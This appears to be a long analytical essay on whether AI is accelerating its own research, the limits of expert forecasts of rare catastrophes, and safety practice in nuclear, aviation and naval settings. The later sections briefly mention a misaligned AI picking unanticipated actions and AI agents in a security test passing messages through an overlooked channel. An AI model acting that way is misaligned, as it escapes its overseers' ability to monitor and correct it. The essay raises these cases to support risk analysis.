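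The main objection to a runaway acceleration is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the team works only 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the team's speed.

This general rule is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company found that once its AI model Claude was writing most of the code, development was limited by how fast people could review it.

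How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. If researchers who think harder can manage with fewer experiments, thought and computing power are substitutes. If every idea needs a large test regardless, they are complements, and extra thinking doesn't help without more computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from data on AI developers and got opposite answers from two models. Thought and computing power were strong substitutes in the first model but strong complements in the second, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. Under the second model, AI researchers could not produce explosive progress without more computing power.

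Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This is a good answer if experiments stay the same size, but a weaker one if each generation of AI needs larger experiments than the last, because the freed computing power then goes into larger experiments instead of more of them. Nobody outside the developers has good data on whether experiments are growing.

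The supply of human labour can also limit how fast AI improves itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI may improve. It may become more efficient, so that the same chips supply more AI labour, or more capable, so that fewer research tasks need a human. Progress in efficiency alone would lead to a shortage of human labour, because a thousand extra AI assistants are not much use if a person still has to choose every experiment. Progress in capability would ease that shortage.

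### Time horizons

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's table of January 2026, shows the horizon doubling every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024.

The choice of period greatly affects forecasts. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would require 3.3 doublings, which would take about ten months at the fastest of these rates and 21 months at the slowest.

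Faster growth since 2024 does not show that AI was improving itself. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January table, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of developers' spending on computing power. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on scored tasks. A developer that spends little on it can increase that spending quickly, but only until it is a large part of the budget. On this account, the acceleration came mostly from people moving money to a better method.

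By the time the forecast could be tested, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A model that passes nearly all the tasks in a test could have a true horizon of 20 hours or 200. This made the best-known record of AI progress less useful for judging whether progress was speeding up, at a time when people most wanted to know.

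### What the developers report

AI developers can see things that public tests cannot measure, such as how much of their research AI now does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The share of work that Claude led does not directly measure how much it sped up research. If Claude had finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly led routine projects. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not yet produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

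OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. A human still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

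Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of the AI that the company's median researcher used. The cost rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover.

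Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. The numbers came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR gave them very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey because its sample was small, because of how it framed the questions, and because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

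AI contributed much less in an outside test by METR, which used a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions.

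The starting point may explain much of this result. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but picks only the easy ones. In an orchard that people have already gone through 82 times, the robot has little to do. In a fresh orchard, it would fill many baskets and then stop, and anyone who watched only the first hour would overestimate it. A test of AI research therefore has to include both new problems and ones whose easy gains have already been made.

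*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found that developers published nothing systematic about how much research they had automated or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. No disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successor.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR published the first detailed outside evidence on 5 November 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its investigators spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered three new, unreleased Anthropic models.

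METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it, so without AI the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one. AI mostly helped human researchers, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it had changed its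 mind about the bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and AI may be improving less on work without clear answers. METR also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster than it was.

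Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's share offering, which the company hoped would value it at $1.4 trillion. A company selling shares has an interest in seeming to progress quickly. METR takes no payment for its work (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*), but developers give it access and free use of their models.

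Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap and so increase the danger. He may be right, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement about the most important part of the evidence. The assessment is still better evidence than the developers' own announcements, because METR was free to reach a conclusion that the company had rejected.

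Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic's filing for its share offering stated that the company "may imminently meet" it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's report that the company already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

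METR's doubt about the July models became public 16 weeks after the date in question. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have made more progress in those 16 weeks than it previously made in seven months. The threshold was meant as a warning, but three more capable models existed by the time outsiders could discuss whether the company had crossed it.

### A single step or a continuing acceleration

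Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", in the essay where he called for a slower pace. That month more than 20 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

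Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read the evidence differently that September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Progress in the best models' public results also looks steady. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the 14 points a year Epoch calculates for the period since September 2024.

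Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. The July note for METR lists some people who use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others who require faster-than-exponential growth, and others who require full automation. Amodei's claim that the feedback has started and Cunningham and colleagues' claim that it does not yet sustain itself can both be true.

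They also look at different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who sees only Anthropic's public models could reasonably describe a single jump, at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That description is harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the case for a continuing acceleration depends heavily on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

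A doubled pace of AI progress could be a one-time gain from coding agents, like the gain from a better microscope, or part of a process in which each improvement leads to a larger one. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI must have sped up the research work itself by far more than double, because it does not directly supply extra chips or data. This follows if computing power is a tight constraint. But a tight constraint would also make the next doubling harder, so the argument is better evidence that AI is already very useful than that the acceleration will continue.

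The surprise at METR's result counts against the slow reading. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, well-informed people were too cautious about the past year, though they may still be right that progress will level off.

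Revenue has an advantage as a test because customers pay only for AI that is useful to them, but the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. Todd's test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the total.

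The clearest evidence for continuing feedback would be a pace that keeps rising while computing power and staff grow no faster than before. If the twofold speed-up was a single step, Anthropic should make as much progress in the next 12 months as it would have made in about two years at the old pace. If its pace doubles again over those 12 months, the figure should be about 2.9 years. METR's interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so another year of equally noisy data might barely distinguish the two cases.

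Better data would distinguish between them sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams get, which would measure the bottleneck directly. Tests that include open-ended research would show whether the speed-up extends beyond tasks with clear answers. Similar data from other developers are needed to tell whether it also occurs outside Anthropic.

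Even good measurements of the pace of AI progress might come late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a virus. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, just as an outbreak can be growing while there are still only a few cases. Developers could look for this change earlier by tracing how much each model contributes to its successor, but they would have to do so before release, using records that only they hold.

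## Expert forecasts of unlikely catastrophes

Governments and companies ask experts to estimate the probability of a disaster, because even an early and accurate measurement of AI progress would not show how likely one is. Anyone can compare forecasts of weather or elections with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities.

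### How many forecasts a check would need

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance of happening. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about ten will happen, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If 30 happen, the forecasts were too low.

If the forecaster instead gives each event a chance of 1 in 10,000, and is right, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 100 will happen. But that would also be the likely result if the true chance were 1 in a million, or even 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 forecasts without an event to show that 1 in 10,000 was too high. Showing that it was right to within about 20 per cent would take about 100 events, and therefore about a million forecasts.

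These forecasts also have to be about separate events. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes a project that studied over a million forecasts, but thousands of volunteers made them, many answering the same questions. Someone who gave ten kinds of global catastrophe a 1-in-10,000 chance every year would need 3,000 years to make 30,000 forecasts.

Ordinary forecasting scores hardly reveal this kind of error. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 1 per cent when the truth is 0.1 per cent worsens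 the expected score by only 0.00008. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would take about a hundred million.

Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts would be needed with either score. That is still several hundred times the number of questions in the largest tournament on existential risk.

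### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful for important decisions, ran that tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

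The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so for distant events they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. This works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, but it may only reward people for guessing the consensus if there is little evidence to think about.

The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. The specialists disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 12 per cent or more.

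The median biosecurity specialist put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 per cent. The organisers asked this question only in surveys before and after the main tournament. The specialists' figure is based on very few people, as 14 answered the first survey and seven the second.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. A follow-up study traced much of the dispute over AI to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom were behind the tournament, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes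 are hard to find.

### What the first results showed

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for specialists. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same general advance in AI led to all of them.

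The specialists' confidence in technology helped them less on climate. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

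The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust. It found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about extinction, so the optimists and the pessimists had equally good records.

The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score the next group of questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of mental work. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. Both groups made these forecasts in 2022, before the test results that surprised them.

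### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

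Neither number is easy to check. By the rule of three, it would take 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out even the higher rate. The past doesn't settle the matter, because the rate it suggests depends on whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory. If it did, one such epidemic in the past 50 years would suggest a rate of about 2 per cent a year, with enormous uncertainty. If it did not, the record may be compatible with 0.3 per cent or much less.

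The trial of AI help for laboratory novices made it possible to check forecasts on a related question against actual results. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters did best, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

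The forecasters had thus underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory, so no single correction would fix both errors. The trial changed their view of the danger only slightly. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Thirty of them did not change their forecast, and nine raised it.

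Their forecasts moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results of the trial, and agreement alone doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate.

### From capability to catastrophe

It may seem that experts who underestimated AI must also have underestimated the danger. This depends on how they connected the two. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI system a 10 per cent chance of gaining some ability by 2030. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent if it does and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't:

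*(0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 0.1%) = 0.19%*

If the ability arrives, her forecast should rise about fivefold, to 1 per cent. Another forecaster might think the ability makes no difference, because few people would misuse it or because safeguards would stop them. His forecast should stay the same, even if he badly misjudged the technology.

The first forecaster's estimate of 1 per cent may also be wrong, and the ability's early arrival does not show whether it is too high or too low. But the early arrival leaves less time to build safeguards, which is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat. How much to raise it depends on how people respond, which AI test scores do not measure.

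### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of the published probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a reliable theory to persuade a sceptic. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should occur. Forecasters of extinction from AI have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave, and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

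Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. But they deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, since they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. That principle is about who must justify a policy, so it provides no evidence about the size of the risk.

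If governments use any of the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because earlier research found that superforecasters outperform specialists. The tournament's first results have since weakened this argument, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and superforecasters did worse than specialists on AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case about biology in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to be both extremely infectious and almost always fatal, and it would have to reach isolated communities despite quarantines. Thorstad argues that people who give high estimates have not shown in enough detail how this could happen. His objection is a good reason to distrust an estimate of a 1 per cent chance of extinction. It is a much weaker objection to estimates of a pandemic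 that kills millions, because such a pandemic would not need to reach everyone.

### The number implicit in a decision

People who refuse to give a probability still have to decide what to do. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. On expected loss alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above:

*$1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 10,000*

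A government that declines the precaution is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if it never mentions a number.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who call for policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible" and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman points out that both statements rely on an implicit model of what will happen. She also thinks numbers are clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", which people interpret very differently.

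Numbers also make it possible to find contradictions in a person's beliefs, as one of Hickman's own examples happens to show. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million and gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in 1,000. These beliefs contradict each other, because 1 per cent of one in 1,000 is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate of the overall risk. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be "worrying".

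Hickman's reply shows that an official who avoids numbers still has to make the judgement, but it doesn't show that any particular number is reliable. The break-even figure of 1 in 10,000 is calculated from the cost of the precaution and the size of the disaster, so it is not an estimate of how likely the disaster is. An official can use it to check whether the evidence puts the risk clearly above or below that level, though the evidence may do neither. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a median of 3 per cent should not be presented to a minister as a measurement.

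### Scenario writers and underwriters

Part of the trouble is that a question such as "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" leaves each forecaster to imagine a different disaster. The scheme that Carpenter and colleagues propose would give everyone the same disaster to price. Each round has four steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one disaster, including who did what, where and when.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
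3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts on another.

The combined figure is the sum of probability times loss for every disaster that has happened or that somebody has described. If underwriters estimate that a scenario has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a $50 billion loss, it adds $50 million a year. An analyst who looks only at past events would miss that amount.

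Separating the two jobs also limits the effect of a frightening story, because the underwriters can still decide that the catastrophe a writer describes is extremely unlikely. But this helps only if the underwriters are calmer or better informed than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues accept that if both groups are too anxious, the process could lead a regulator to ban something without good reason.

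American terrorism insurers provide a precedent for the scheme's estimates of losses, but not for its estimates of probability. In the Atlanta exercise, the government specified 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. It asked insurers for their losses, which they could work out from the properties and workers they covered, but not for the probability of the attack. A precise scenario makes losses easier to estimate but probability harder, because an attack at that exact place and time is almost impossible. The underwriters would have to decide which similar attacks each scenario represents and avoid counting the same attack under more than one scenario.

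The scheme doesn't solve the problem of calibration either. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no one can check the estimates until a disaster occurs, and their model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently rate one-in-a-million events at 1 in 10,000, more rounds will repeat the error. The underwriters' experience with hurricanes or car accidents does not show that they can estimate the risk of an AI disaster better than the tournament's forecasters.

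Some disasters will also remain unimagined. Writers may favour vivid stories or the risks they know best, and one failure can set off another that the underwriters priced separately. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might choose a course of action because nobody had anticipated it. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for outsiders to criticise the estimates.

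The scenarios may be more useful than the probabilities experts assign to them. A detailed scenario can show a step at which someone could prevent the disaster. For example, if a writer had described AI agents in a security test exchanging messages through an overlooked channel, a developer could have looked for such channels before the Hugging Face attack, even without knowing how likely the attack was.

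## Safety cultures in high-hazard industries

People can take precautions against an accident without knowing how likely it is, and nuclear power stations, airlines and navies have done so for decades. They rely partly on equipment and partly on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation handles danger in its daily work.

The term "safety culture" dates from the international review of the Chernobyl disaster. In August 1986, four months after the explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a meeting of experts in Vienna. Its nuclear safety advisers introduced the term in their report on the meeting without defining it. They defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that put nuclear safety first and give each safety problem the attention its importance deserves.

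The advisers expected every nuclear manager to reply "But this is what we do already", so they added questions that an outsider could check, such as whether staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unexpected happens. They also warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

Soviet officials had told the Vienna meeting that Chernobyl's operators were almost entirely to blame. As more evidence came out, the IAEA's advisers put more weight on the reactor's design. Inserting fully withdrawn control rods to shut the reactor down could at first increase its power. Engineers had discovered this at the Ignalina plant in 1983, but nobody corrected the fault or made sure other plants knew about it. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had exposed weaknesses in the same type of reactor, but Chernobyl's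 operators did not know its cause. The advisers still thought the operators had acted badly, especially in changing a test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. But they concluded that safety culture was deficient among Soviet designers and regulators too.

The advisers could document the lost warnings, so their diagnosis is convincing in this case. It is less useful as a general explanation of accidents, because anyone who looks for bad attitudes after an explosion will probably find some.

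### Layers, margins and the authority to stop

Engineers put several barriers between a hazard and the public because they do not know which one will fail. This protects the public as long as the barriers do not all fail for the same reason.

Backups give much less protection against a mistake in the design than against the failure of a part. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose parts all worked as specified. As the landing legs unfolded, they produced stray signals. The software treated these as a touchdown, as its engineers had intended, and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending. A backup computer running the same software would have shut them off too. Leveson and colleagues consider backups among the least effective and most expensive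 ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one.

Safety margins protect against loads and errors of unknown size. Aviation regulators generally require an airliner's structure to bear 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

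Managers may also be unaware of a danger that is obvious to the people doing the work. On American aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor can therefore abort a landing without asking permission. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because the sailor can only make the situation safer. The sky around a carrier is usually almost empty, so the aircraft can go round again. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has led to near misses.

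The authority to stop is also useless if people are afraid to use it. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship off Hawaii, and nine people on the ship died. The submarine's crew had been reliable until hours before the accident, but according to APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, two crew members who had a duty to question their captain's actions did not.

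### Near-miss reporting in aviation

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are much more common than disasters, but the people who know about them often have reasons to keep quiet. The TWA crash of 1974 followed a near miss that United had reported only to its own pilots. After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

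1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. Experienced analysts read it and alert the FAA or others if the hazard looks urgent.
3. The analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove names and anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. They add the anonymous account to a database that anyone can search.

Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The IAEA's advisers likewise warned managers not to punish errors in a way that encourages people to hide them.

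NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System helps people learn how things can go wrong in aviation. A pilot can report a confusing chart before anyone has recognized it as a hazard. Because reporting is voluntary, researchers cannot use the reports to work out how often such events occur. NASA treats the number of reports as a lower limit on the number of events.

Near misses can help to put an upper bound on the disaster rate, but only in combination with other evidence. Suppose that 20,000 operations produce 20 near misses and no disaster, and that the same last barrier stopped all 20. By the rule of three, the disaster rate is below 3 in 20,000, or 150 in a million. The near misses alone do not improve this bound, because 20 successes cannot rule out a barrier that fails 14 per cent of the time. But suppose that engineers also test the barrier 1,000 times without a failure, which limits its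 failure rate to about 0.3 per cent:

*1 near miss per 1,000 operations × 0.003 = 3 in a million*

This rough limit is 50 times lower than the first. It holds only if the barrier works as well in a real emergency as in a test, and if no disaster can happen unless the barrier fails.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

People inside an organisation can stop noticing a danger, or prefer not to know about it. The IAEA's advisers therefore recommended regular reviews by competent people outside the normal chain of command. At Chernobyl, operators had put the reactor in a state that no independent safety body had examined.

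A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives reviewers something definite to examine. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case guards against assumptions that nobody has stated or checked. A laboratory that claims a virus will not reach the public, for example, would have to show that its filters stop the virus, that workers notice when they have been exposed, and that they isolate themselves in time. An inspector can then ask for the filter tests and drill records, and may discover that the laboratory has no evidence that workers notice exposures.

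A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without examining it properly, and the Ministry of Defence had supervised it badly.

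Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assume an aircraft is safe will use a safety case to document that safety, and will not look hard for evidence against it. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He suggested the name "risk case" to encourage people to look for danger, but a new name would not help much if the same people kept looking for reassurance.

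### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that ran hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than one would expect from their complexity. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the group, Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers and with the people who ran air traffic control and a power grid.

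*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes carrier flights as the closest of all these activities to the "edge of the envelope". Crews worked in extreme conditions and faced the sharpest conflict between safety and efficiency. They coped partly by checking one another. For instance, at least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, while a senior officer supervised them.

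Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague later described five habits such organisations share. Their members treat small failures as possible signs of large ones and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to front-line work, and they prepare to recover from errors they fail to prevent. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

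### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already reached a gloomier conclusion from the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run them. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and in a tightly coupled system trouble spreads so fast that people have little chance to stop it.

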